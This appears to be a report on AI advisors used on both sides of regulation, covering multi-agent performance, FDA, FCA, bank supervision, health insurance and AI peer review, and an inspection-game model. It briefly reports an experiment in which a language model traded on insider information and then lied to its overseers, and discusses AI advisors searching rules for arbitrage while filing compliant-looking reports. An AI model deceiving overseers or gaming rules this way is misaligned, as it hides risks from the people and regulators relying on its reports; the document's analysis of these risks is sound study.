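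Checking matters within a team of agents. Kim and colleagues estimate from records of the runs that errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones, where the lead agent could catch mistakes. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

### One agent with broader access

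Engineers can also divide a system between an agent and the software it uses, by giving the agent a catalogue of narrow tools, such as one that creates a customer record and another that updates an order. This is a traditional form of modular design, since people decide in advance what each tool does. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared the catalogue with two less structured arrangements. In one, the agent used a web browser as an employee would. In the other, it wrote its own commands in a terminal, a text window that gives direct access to the software. Every arrangement had only one agent, so the results do not show whether teams of agents are better.

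On 729 tasks in three business platforms, agents with a catalogue of tools completed 33 to 39%, depending on the model. Browser agents completed 69 to 80% and terminal agents 73 to 79%, and the terminal was much cheaper. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a task cost an average of $0.56 through the terminal and $3.29 through the browser. The size of the catalogue did not explain the result. Agents completed at most 18.5% of the tasks with 83 narrow tools on one platform, but 56 to 69% with seven general tools on another. Replacing the catalogue with a single general tool closed nearly all of the gap, so most of the benefit came from flexible access rather than the terminal itself.

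The researchers work at ServiceNow, which makes one of the three platforms, and most of the tasks needed only a few operations. Even so, the results support Ngo's earlier doubt about structures that people design in advance. When Bechard and colleagues let the terminal agent save notes for later tasks, it built its own reusable parts, 38 files of procedures and pitfalls that nobody had specified, and the average cost on ServiceNow fell by 44%.

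An institution may still prefer the narrow catalogue for its most sensitive systems, because a tool that can only read loan records cannot change them, whatever the agent's instructions or mistakes. The success rates don't reflect this benefit, since they measure only whether the agent made the requested change, not whether it changed anything else. A separate audit of the agents' changes found that unintended ones were rare. An institution that gives an agent more general access has to rely more on permissions elsewhere, such as limits on the agent's account.

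### Thousands of agents from one supplier

Two research runs announced in September 2026 used far more agents than these experiments. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that about 950 of Anthropic's Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. Credit for both results is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research on a similar system at the University of Copenhagen, thinks people probably guided Anthropic's search more than the company suggested.

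Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents and warned that communication would use too much of a fixed budget in larger teams. The large runs do not contradict this, because neither company had to limit its team to the budget a single agent would have. The tasks are also easy to divide, since different agents can search different parts of a database or try different approaches to a proof. In mathematics, a program can check a finished proof, so thousands of failed attempts do little harm if one succeeds. Reliable outside checking is one of three conditions under which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expects communication between agents to help. The others are that agents hold different information and that they run on models that make different mistakes.

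Such runs show that a very large team can succeed. To measure how much the agents gained from working together, the companies would have to compare them with the same number of agents that exchanged no messages.

Anthropic's agents were all Claude, and OpenAI's ran on the company's own technology. If most agents in each run were copies of one model, only the division of work was modular, not the underlying system. There would still be thousands of services under Drexler's broad definition, but one flaw in the model could affect all of them. An institution told that its advisor consists of 50 specialised agents should therefore ask how many different models they run on.

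### General ability spread across many agents

Some researchers expect the division of labour to go well beyond teams that one company assembles. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out the patchwork hypothesis that artificial general intelligence may first appear across a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They credit Drexler's services model as a precedent, but they worry most about a network that nobody designed as a whole, whereas Drexler was mostly concerned with what developers could build on purpose.

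They give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no single agent could. With enough such groups, and a common way for agents to find and hire one another, the network might eventually be able to do anything a person can routinely do.

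Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and many specialised agents find customers. How densely these agents connect depends on the cost of connecting them. Companies have begun to adopt shared standards for communication between agents, which Tomašev and colleagues think may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. A better program for assigning tasks could also suddenly raise the network's abilities without changing any individual agent.

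There might be no clear moment when a patchwork of this kind emerges. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but they have no equivalent point for testing a network, because nobody releases it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve many kinds of problems that none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

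The hypothesis depends partly on individual agents having large gaps in their abilities. When the paper appeared in December 2025, most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than about three hours. Models have improved much since then, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger agent has less to gain from partners. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of one model, which makes them easier to coordinate. But copies have the same skills and gaps, so they can complement one another only through different tools, instructions or information.

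Access to information may be the most durable of these differences. A better model can learn to parse filings, write code and plan, but it still cannot read a loan file it is not authorized to open. If a patchwork persists as models improve, differences in access rights will probably explain it more than differences in ability.

### What keeps institutions' systems apart

A single system that did the work of both the bank's advisor and the supervisor's would have all the information that the two institutions now hold separately. By the data processing inequality, it could in principle judge a loan at least as well as either advisor can now. Confidentiality, permissions, liability and ownership give the institutions reasons not to build it, but each reason is weaker in some respects than it first appears.

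Confidentiality is the most obvious reason to keep the advisors separate, since neither institution may show the other everything it holds. But splitting up evidence can lead to worse decisions, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found in an experiment where five agents had to choose one of four candidates. Every agent read the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each also read two of six additional facts, which together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five agents, debating freely, chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. All five mentioned both of their additional facts in only 6% of cases.

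This was an artificial task for a small model, and better models may share what they know more reliably. But those agents could communicate freely and had no reason to withhold information, while a bank and its supervisor have legal and strategic reasons to do so. The difficulty of sharing information between agents also gives institutions a reason to pool it where the law allows. German lenders already do something like this when they rely on the same SCHUFA score. Confidentiality therefore keeps systems separate only as long as no intermediary may lawfully combine their data.

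Permissions limit what a system may do rather than what it may know. For example, only the bank can sign its filing, and only the supervisor can order an inspection. Within one institution, such limits tend to weaken, because Bechard and colleagues found that agents with broad access finish more tasks, and the managers who see this benefit can also grant the access. Between institutions, someone else has the right to grant access, so the bank's engineers cannot give their advisor access to the supervisor's records, however much that would improve its performance.

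If a joint system misclassified loans and then approved its own classifications, liability could be unclear, because the bank could cite the approval and the supervisor could cite the filing. Each institution therefore has good reason to control the system whose output it signs. But separate systems do not guarantee clear responsibility, as the SCHUFA case showed, and institutions can also divide liability by contract while sharing the software.

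Ownership matters because a bank would not willingly run its business on a system its supervisor controls, and a supervisor could hardly rely on one that a bank controls. But usually neither owns the foundation model, and a supplier can sell the same model to both.

All four are reasons to separate data, authority and responsibility, but none requires different models. A bank and its supervisor could achieve that separation with two copies of the same model that have different access, but both institutions would then be exposed to the same errors.

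A deeper problem with the argument for a joint system is that it needs an agreed measure of "better". Tran and Kiela could compare one agent with several because every question had a correct answer and every agent had the same task. The bank and the supervisor disagree about what a good classification is wherever the rules leave room for judgement. A joint system would have to favour one of them or apply a negotiated compromise, and more computing power would not settle which. Banks that want to catch the same fraudsters have no such conflict, so shared systems are more likely to spread among institutions with the same goal than between a firm and its regulator.

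## Where do institutions on opposite sides already rely on AI?

Institutions with conflicting interests already use AI on the work that passes between them in at least four fields: medicines, finance, health insurance and scholarly publishing. Surveys and official statements give a fair picture of who has adopted what, but the effects are much harder to establish, partly because agencies announce tools long before they evaluate them and the press often describes planned tools as already in use.

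### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews companies' applications to sell new drugs, inspects factories and polices advertising. In June 2025 it introduced Elsa, an internal tool built on a large language model, to help staff read, write and summarise documents. The agency said more than 70% of staff were already using Elsa when it made AI agents available to all employees that December. It suggested using the agents for reviews of new products, inspections and the monitoring of products already on sale, but use was optional and the suggestions do not show how staff used them.

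In May 2026 the FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0, which lets staff build their own agents, and HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data. Staff previously had to upload documents into each chat. At the time of the announcement, engineers had only begun connecting the two systems. Once they finish, staff will be able to ask Elsa questions and get answers drawn from the agency's files.

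The connection creates a legal difficulty, because the FDA may not use one company's application to help it judge another's. The agency stresses that Elsa does not train on company submissions, which keeps trade secrets out of the model itself, but a tool that can search every file can still bring one company's data into an answer about another. In *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of what FDA officials told a conference, Turow (2026) points out that some data used to stay separate only because the old systems were clumsy. Staff could now combine them by accident, and the affected company might never know. The FDA has tools that limit which of its centres can see which data, and officials said they can trace where retrieved information came from.

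Most evidence of Elsa's effects comes from the FDA. Jeremy Walsh, then its chief AI officer, said that about 1% of staff regularly used generative AI in early 2025 and that the share had since passed 80%, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. In early pilots, some administrative tasks went from ten days to 20 minutes. These figures measure use and speed, not the quality of reviews. Several employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa regularly cited studies that do not exist and misrepresented research data. Walsh acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make such errors. The FDA says human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and output. If they do, the time saved on a scientific review will be much smaller than the pilots suggest.

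The FDA has to black out confidential commercial information before it releases documents to the public. Turow reports that officials put the accuracy of AI-assisted redaction at 98%. How much this should reassure companies depends on how many of the errors expose manufacturing secrets, because publication can't be undone, while blacking out a harmless sentence does little damage.

Officials also described the tools' limits. Steven Musser, who oversees the FDA's food research, said an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering the quality of the studies. Its answers can also change from one query to the next. Musser called an inspection driven entirely by AI theoretical. However, the FDA does use AI to pick low-risk facilities for a pilot of one-day inspections, and deciding where to look less closely has consequences, as does leaving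 190 bank filings unopened. FDA officials had said publicly that the agency did not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but at the conference they acknowledged using it in connection with letters that warn companies about their advertising.

A more direct link between companies and the agency is at the pilot stage. AstraZeneca and Amgen are the first partners in a scheme to send the FDA data from ongoing clinical trials, so that officials can see a patient's fever or a shrinking tumour without waiting for the company's report. Walsh estimated that this could shorten trials by 20 to 40%. It might also reduce the influence of companies' AI advisors, since a company has less scope to use AI to polish a stream of temperature readings than a written report.

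Companies are preparing for AI to read their submissions. Turow reports that manufacturers are building tools to analyse submissions before they file them, and that industry lawyers already use AI to review promotional material. FDA officials told companies to expect the agency to use AI on their submissions, so Turow advises clients to work out what an AI tool is likely to flag and deal with it first. This is fairly direct evidence that when one side adopts AI, the other has a reason to adopt it too, although Turow does not say how many companies have followed the advice.

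The people who introduced the FDA's AI tools have mostly left. Commissioner Marty Makary, the tools' main champion, resigned in May 2026, the month Elsa 4.0 appeared (Boston 25 News, *FDA fills four senior roles*). Walsh and the acting chief information officer also left. In July, Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, told Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that it was unclear who led and governed AI across the agency. The FDA's reported uses of AI had grown by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

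In September the government created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI and gave it to Jared Seehafer, as BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming* describes. Seehafer has experience of the other side. BioSpace's *Acting CBER, CDER heads become permanent as FDA works to restore stability* notes that Seehafer co-founded and ran Enzyme, a company that uses technology to help drugmakers with compliance. (The FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" on its website, following an executive order that month. The change is one of vocabulary.)

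The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination in November, when the agency had already lost about 20% of its workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). Two weeks later the administration made Sara Brenner acting commissioner, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner* (2026). The safeguard the FDA emphasises most is checking by human experts, which requires enough experts and managers who insist on the checks.

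### Finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, intends to become an "agentic regulator". Its best-known plan is a "market first responder", an agent for supervising about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's overview, says the aim is to give supervisors more time for complex work. The FCA also plans to use generative AI to review documents from firms, and is building tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that come under its money-laundering supervision in 2028.

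The FCA was still developing its market agent in October 2026, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). In June, the FCA's chief executive had described the authority as "exploring" the idea, with a billion rows of data a day to draw on (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). Until the agent is in use, nobody can say how much market abuse it catches or how many firms it wrongly flags.

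False alarms could matter a lot at this scale. If the agent wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,000 firms each week, supervisors would have 90 false alarms to clear every week, and an average firm would face one about every two years. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, recommended AI-enabled supervision but warned that the authority would have to set its thresholds carefully so that closer monitoring did not discourage reasonable risk-taking. MLex's *UK finance regulator told to prepare for increasingly capable AI* (2026) lists AI-enabled supervision among the review's seven recommendations, and the FCA is acting on six of them.

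Some related tools are further along. In August 2026 the FCA launched a service that gives firms machine-readable access to its rules, and is now working on a machine-readable way to collect data from firms. With both in place, a firm's advisor could read a rule and prepare the return it requires, and the FCA's software could process the return before any official saw it. Outside finance, the UK's competition authority already has an in-house tool that scans public tenders for patterns that suggest a cartel among bidders.

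Firms' own use is better documented. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the two surveys covered different firms and asked somewhat different questions. Among the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The results may not hold for the whole sector.

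Sheldon Mills, who led the review, told the Financial Times that regulators would have to adopt AI to match the speed and scale of change in the industry. "It is an arms race," he said, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). The survey supports part of this, since firms are clearly adopting AI quickly. But in an arms race, each side responds to the other, and it is clearer that the FCA is responding to firms than that firms are responding to the FCA, because firms have many commercial reasons to use AI whatever the regulator does.

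Banks in the United States use AI for credit decisions and for keeping up with regulation, among other things, and supervisors have mostly been asking questions about that use. In June 2026 CNA carried a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The examiners also asked whether an AI tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank had a "kill switch" and who was authorised to use it, and how the bank holds suppliers and their subcontractors to its own standards.

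By October, US supervisors were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can audit an agent's decisions afterwards, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), another Reuters report with unnamed sources. Supervisors asked euro-zone banks to map AI across their businesses and suppliers and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps. The European Central Bank had also given banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

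At the same time, US and UK supervisors are encouraging banks to use more AI by asking them to use the most advanced models to find weaknesses in their software. The US agencies were still gathering information in October and had not told banks what to do. Neither Reuters report mentions supervisors asking about AI that drafts the returns banks send them, even though supervisors rely on those returns to judge everything else.

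### Health insurance

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, a step called prior authorization. After the treatment, the insurer reviews the claim and decides how much to pay. A 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators, found that 84% of large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose, such as disease management. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% used it for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims.

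Hospitals use AI to assemble clinical evidence, fill in insurers' forms and draft appeals. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, also describes "ambient scribes", which turn conversations between doctors and patients into written records. Most suppliers sell mainly to one side, but Mello and colleagues found some that sell collaborative products to both.

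A hypothetical case shows how these tools can interact. A patient has knee pain, and the doctor wants an MRI scan. The insurer covers the scan only after six weeks of physical therapy, which the patient has completed.

| Step | Hospital's side | Insurer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | A scribe writes up the conversation but leaves out the therapy. | |
| Request | A tool takes facts from the write-up and drafts a case for the scan. The doctor signs it. | A tool compares the request with the coverage rules and finds no therapy. |
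| Denial | | The tool summarises the file for a medical reviewer, who denies the request. Another tool drafts the letter. |
| Appeal | A tool rates the denial as likely to fail on appeal, finds the therapy in an older record and drafts a letter. | A second reviewer reads the letter and approves the scan. |
| Payment | A tool suggests billing codes for the visit and the scan. | A tool checks the codes against the record and recommends a payment. |

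The insurer's reviewer applied the rule correctly to an incomplete file. This looks like a wrongful denial to the hospital's staff and a poor request to the insurer's. Each institution's staff see only part of the sequence and may not know that the other side used AI. Mello and colleagues report that less than a quarter of insurers tell hospitals and doctors when they use AI.

The last row concerns money more than care. KFF notes that AI-written records can help hospitals maximise payments by assigning billing codes that have higher rates. A higher code may be accurate, because a busy doctor might have forgotten to record part of the work, or it may overstate what happened. A rise in average payments would not show which was the case, so someone would have to compare a sample of records with the care patients received.

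Insurers say that medical professionals make the final decision to deny care, and many insurers pledged in 2025 to have such professionals review denials that involve clinical issues. They also say AI can make claims review faster and more accurate. In class actions that are still in the courts, patients argue that insurers used algorithms to deny claims without assessing them individually. Mello and colleagues see a weakness in the insurers' defence even where a professional reviews every denial, because the professional may form an opinion from an AI-prepared summary before looking at anything else.

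Neither account includes much measurement. Mello and colleagues call concrete evidence on how widely insurers and hospitals use these tools, and how well they work, "scarce". The figures they cite mostly describe the system into which AI was introduced. In one study of Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people, insurers reversed nearly 82% of appealed prior authorization denials. Few people appeal, so we cannot infer from this figure what share of all denials are wrong. The figure also does not isolate any effect of AI.

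Even a clear change in appeals would be hard to interpret. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, and hospitals appeal 50 and win 41, a success rate of 82%. AI then makes appeals cheap enough that hospitals file 500, of which they win 300. The success rate has fallen to 60%, which the insurer could cite as evidence that hospitals now file weaker appeals. But 259 more patients have received approval, which a hospital could cite as evidence that the insurer had been wrongly denying care. Both could be right, so researchers would need to judge the individual cases to tell how much of the extra work was worthwhile.

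Mello and colleagues compare the speed of adoption on both sides to an arms race. They also describe how wrongful denials could persist while the number of appeals falls. Some tools use an insurer's past behaviour to predict whether an appeal will succeed. If the insurer has always refused a certain treatment, the tool may rate appeals for it as hopeless, and the hospital stops appealing. The insurer then has a reason to keep refusing, and its new refusals become further evidence that appeals are hopeless.

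### Scholarly publishing

Researchers submit papers to a conference, and volunteer reviewers help its organisers decide which to accept. Authors want their papers accepted and reviewers are supposed to find faults, so their aims are partly opposed, though most reviewers are also authors. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people.

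The organisers responded by giving each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the system finished in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated computing credits. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, and it could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then checked its draft review for unsupported claims before producing the final version. The AI review gave no score and did not replace any human reviewer.

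Authors and committee members then rated human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews were rated better on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They were rated worse on overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points) and making technical errors (by 0.22). Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

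These results measure opinions, and respondents chose whether to take part. Only 575 of the 5,834 responses were from authors rating an AI review, compared with nearly 23,000 papers. Authors also liked the AI reviews better than committee members did. For a firm and its regulator, the most relevant finding may be that 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. People can find an advisor useful but seldom change their minds because of it, or at least seldom notice that they have.

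Authors also get help from AI, sometimes supplied by the conference itself. The International Conference on Machine Learning offered authors feedback from a Google tool before its 2026 deadline, and about 4,500 papers received it, usually within about half an hour. The conference kept this feedback separate from peer review, so reviewers never saw it (ICML, 2026).

Other authors seem to rely on AI for much of the writing. NeurIPS (2026), another large AI conference, ran a detector on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Of 969 papers, 273 (28.2%) got the maximum score, meaning the detector found AI-generated text in every part of the paper, though AI may not have written every word. Audits had put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would be at most about one paper in this set. The same detector had earlier flagged only 1% of the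 papers accepted at another 2026 conference, so the practice may be much more common in some kinds of paper than in others.

Both authors and reviewers therefore use AI, and Biswas and colleagues note that some reviewers have done so despite explicit guidance not to. But these figures come from different conferences and do not show what happens when an AI reviewer assesses an AI-assisted paper, or whether each side's use of AI is driving the other's. Submissions to AAAI doubled, and the organisers turned to AI to help cope, but Biswas and colleagues do not attribute the growth to AI-assisted writing.

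A conference could test the interaction directly by comparing AI reviews of papers written with and without AI. NeurIPS (2026) designed an experiment that covers only reviewers' use of AI. It randomly assigns reviewers to work unassisted, with an AI assistant they can use freely, or with one that comes with structured guidance. Random assignment would separate the assistant's effect from differences between reviewers who choose to use one and those who don't, which the AAAI survey could not do.

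### How far the comparison with a regulator goes

Insurance and publishing are useful comparisons because, as in much supervision, a person with little time has to judge a document prepared by someone with an interest in the outcome. They also suggest that it matters when the reviewer sees the AI's output. At AAAI, the AI review arrived alongside at least two human reviews, and few committee members reported changing their minds. An insurer's reviewer may start from an AI summary and never form an independent view. A supervisor that uses AI to prepare case files is in the same position as the insurer's reviewer, even if it calls the tool a second opinion.

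The comparison is weaker on incentives. An insurer usually saves money when it denies a claim, and the hospital loses that money. A regulator does not profit from rejecting a sound filing, although its officials may fear blame for accepting a bad one. Evidence that insurers' AI leads to more denials would therefore be a poor reason to expect regulators' AI to reject more filings. Conference reviewers have no comparable financial stake, but they judge merit among papers competing for places, whereas a bank can meet its capital requirement regardless of how many other banks meet theirs.

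These institutions differ most in their legal powers. An insurer can ask a hospital for more records and refuse to pay until it gets them, and a reviewer can ask an author for data. Neither can ordinarily order the other side to open up its AI system, but regulators sometimes can. KFF notes that the Texas insurance commissioner may at any time inspect an automated system used to review treatment requests. The questions to banks about audit trails and kill switches also carry more weight because the authorities asking them can impose requirements later. If AI-drafted filings became longer and harder to check, a supervisor could demand the underlying data or change the form of the filing, whereas an insurer might only be able to buy a better tool.

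Such powers have little effect without people to use them. One large insurer had adopted about 1,000 AI tools, and Mello and colleagues consider it unrealistic for even the company itself to oversee that many meaningfully. An outside inspector would have fewer staff and less knowledge of the tools.

Traditional Medicare, which the US government runs itself, is piloting AI for prior authorization of certain services in six states, with technology companies administering the process. The government acts as an insurer in this pilot, but it also writes the programme's rules and has public duties that a private insurer lacks, so changes in denials and appeals would be better evidence about regulators than the same changes at a private company.

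Banks also learn more slowly from regulators' decisions than hospitals do from insurers'. A hospital sends an insurer many requests and gets an answer to each, so the hospital's tools have plenty of data on what the insurer approves. A bank might wait years between inspections and learn little about why it was chosen. This has so far made supervisors harder to predict than insurers, but continuous monitoring, such as the FCA plans, could give firms far more frequent feedback.

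## How does a firm's AI advisor change its regulator's task?

A regulator influences a firm mostly through the people who run it. It writes rules, checks whether the firm follows them and penalises violations, and managers who want to avoid penalties make the firm comply. An AI advisor can weaken this arrangement by putting a system that penalties cannot affect between the managers and the firm's conduct, and by making it easier to search for conduct that earns more and still looks compliant. The regulator's own advisor may offset some of this by making inspections cheaper. The evidence comes from economic theory, a simulation and a set of laboratory tests, and none of it measures the effect at a real regulator.

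### What penalties can reach

A principal–agent problem arises when one party depends on another whose interests differ and whose actions it cannot fully observe, as a supervisor depends on a bank. The usual remedy is to give the bank its own reasons to behave, such as fines and lost bonuses. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that AI turns this one-sided problem into a two-sided one, which they call "principal-agent–AI", because the bank has to control an AI system that fines and lost bonuses do not affect. (Developers do use numerical rewards when they train a model, but a fine that arrives two years after a filing is not one of them.)

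Danielsson and Uthemann cite a 2024 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, who instructed a language model to maximise profits and comply with securities laws. When the model received private information, it traded on it illegally and then gave its overseers a false account. The experiment shows that an instruction to obey the law can fail. It provides less evidence about the effect of fines, because it included no managers who would have had to pay them.

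The obvious reply is that a fine can still influence the managers, who decide how much testing to pay for. Suppose a bank's advisor wrongly puts loans in the safer class in 10% of filings, and better testing would cut this to 2%. The supervisor finds one such filing in five and fines the bank 500. Testing then saves the bank 0.08 × 0.2 × 500 = 8 per filing. If testing costs 10, the bank does without it. A fine of 1,000 raises the saving to 16, so the bank pays for the testing and its advisor makes fewer errors. (This leaves out the capital that the bank saves through the errors, which is a further reason not to look for them.)

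The fine works in this example only because the managers can buy a test that lowers the error rate. If no such test were available, a larger fine could only lead the bank to stop using the advisor or keep paying the fines. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well managers can control their advisors, which varies from task to task.

Britain relies heavily on penalties for individuals. Since 2016 its Senior Managers and Certification Regime has made the most senior decision-makers in financial firms accountable for their actions. According to the Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), many people believe the regime has made firms safer, though this is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

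The regime's requirements are less clear for a manager whose department relies on AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. In October the FCA published 20 brief case studies of good and poor practice but proposed no new rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) traces the case studies to the committee's inquiry. The examples of good practice include senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, so staff had no clear route for raising risks when they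 emerged.

BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) thinks the FCA's findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. This matters because a penalty deters best when managers know how to avoid it. But if "reasonable steps" comes to mean a signed testing plan, managers will produce testing plans whether or not the advisor's classifications improve.

Blame may also be hard to assign after something goes wrong. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann warn that investigators may be unable to tell whether the bank, its supplier, an executive or the model's developers were responsible, partly because the AI leaves a limited audit trail. Penalties could then fall on the wrong people, or give firms a reason to keep their systems opaque. Holding the bank responsible for whatever it files, regardless of who built the advisor, avoids part of this difficulty, but does not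 settle which individual at the bank should answer for a mistake. The FCA already takes this approach to consumers, holding firms that use AI responsible for how their customers fare.

The bank's managers may also be victims. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* predicts that most malicious use of AI in finance will come from employees who stay within the law but harm society and sometimes their own employer. When they harm the bank, its supervisor and managers share an interest in better internal controls.

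In the talk slides *AI and Financial Stability*, Danielsson (2025) responds to the failure of rewards and penalties by putting a human expert in charge. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves doubt this remedy, because people cannot oversee systems that act at machine speed, and firms that remove people from the process gain an advantage over those that don't. Both objections are stronger for trading than for a quarterly capital filing, where another day of checking does little harm. The greater danger with a filing is automation bias, because even an expert with plenty of time may approve whatever the advisor has drafted.

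### Searching the rules for cheaper arrangements

Even an obedient advisor can make supervision harder if it is told to reduce the cost of compliance. It could do this through regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity to meet the letter of a rule while avoiding the rule's purpose or cost. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of the leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can own or owe relative to its capital, however safe its assets seem. An AI system could look for arrangements, perhaps using derivatives, that are economically equivalent to borrowing but count for less under the rule.

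Suppose a bank must hold 3 euros of capital for every 100 euros of exposure. If it borrows 100 million euros to buy shares, it needs 3 million euros of capital. It could instead sign a contract that pays it the gains on the same shares and charges it the losses. If the rule counts that contract as only 10 million euros of exposure, the bank needs 300,000 euros of capital but still loses 20 million euros if the shares fall by a fifth.

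Banks structured transactions to reduce their capital charges long before AI, with the help of expensive lawyers and traders. An AI advisor makes each additional attempt cheap. It can generate many versions of a transaction, calculate the capital charge for each and keep the version with the lowest charge. The same advisor may also prepare the supervisor's reports. Danielsson and Uthemann expect private AI systems to supply the required information in the required format while also optimising against the requirements. The supervisor could then receive a complete and accurate report and still learn little about the bank's risks.

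*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* argues that AI should generally help with day-to-day supervision, because data are plentiful, rules rarely change and mistakes do little harm. But those conditions also help a bank's advisor, since an automated search needs a fixed rule and plenty of data. Which side benefits more is an empirical question, but Danielsson and Uthemann support their answer only with argument.

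Fines do little against arbitrage, because the bank has broken no rule. The supervisor has to change the rule, or judge the arrangement by its results. It can punish outright violations if it finds them. Game theory gives a simple way to calculate how AI on either side changes the outcome.

### An inspection game

In an inspection game, a firm decides whether to violate a rule and a regulator decides whether to inspect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The firm gains g from a violation. An inspection costs the regulator c and finds a violation with probability d, which may be well below one. If the regulator finds the violation, the firm pays a penalty P and the regulator averts harm worth H.

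If the regulator always inspected, the firm would comply and the inspections would waste money. If it never inspected, the firm would always violate the rules. So in equilibrium each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

The firm is indifferent when its gain equals the expected penalty. If the regulator inspects with probability q, this means g = q × d × P, so:

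q = g/(dP)

The regulator is indifferent when the cost of an inspection equals the harm it can expect to avert. If the firm violates with probability v, this means c = v × d × H, so:

v = c/(dH)

The formulas hold only if g is below dP and c is below dH. If g is above dP, the firm gains by violating even when an inspection is certain, and if c is above dH, inspecting is not worth the cost to the regulator even when a violation is certain.

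Let g = 100, P = 500, d = 0.8, c = 20 and H = 400. The regulator then inspects 25% of the time and the firm violates 6.25% of the time. Suppose the regulator's AI cuts the cost of an inspection from 20 to 4, or the firm's AI makes violations harder to spot and cuts d from 0.8 to 0.4, or both. The last column of the table is the sum of the harm the regulator fails to prevent and its spending on inspections.

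| | Regulator inspects | Firm violates | Expected loss per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25% | 6.25% | 25 |
| Regulator's AI only (c = 4) | 25% | 1.25% | 5 |
| Firm's AI only (d = 0.4) | 50% | 12.5% | 50 |
| Both | 50% | 2.5% | 10 |

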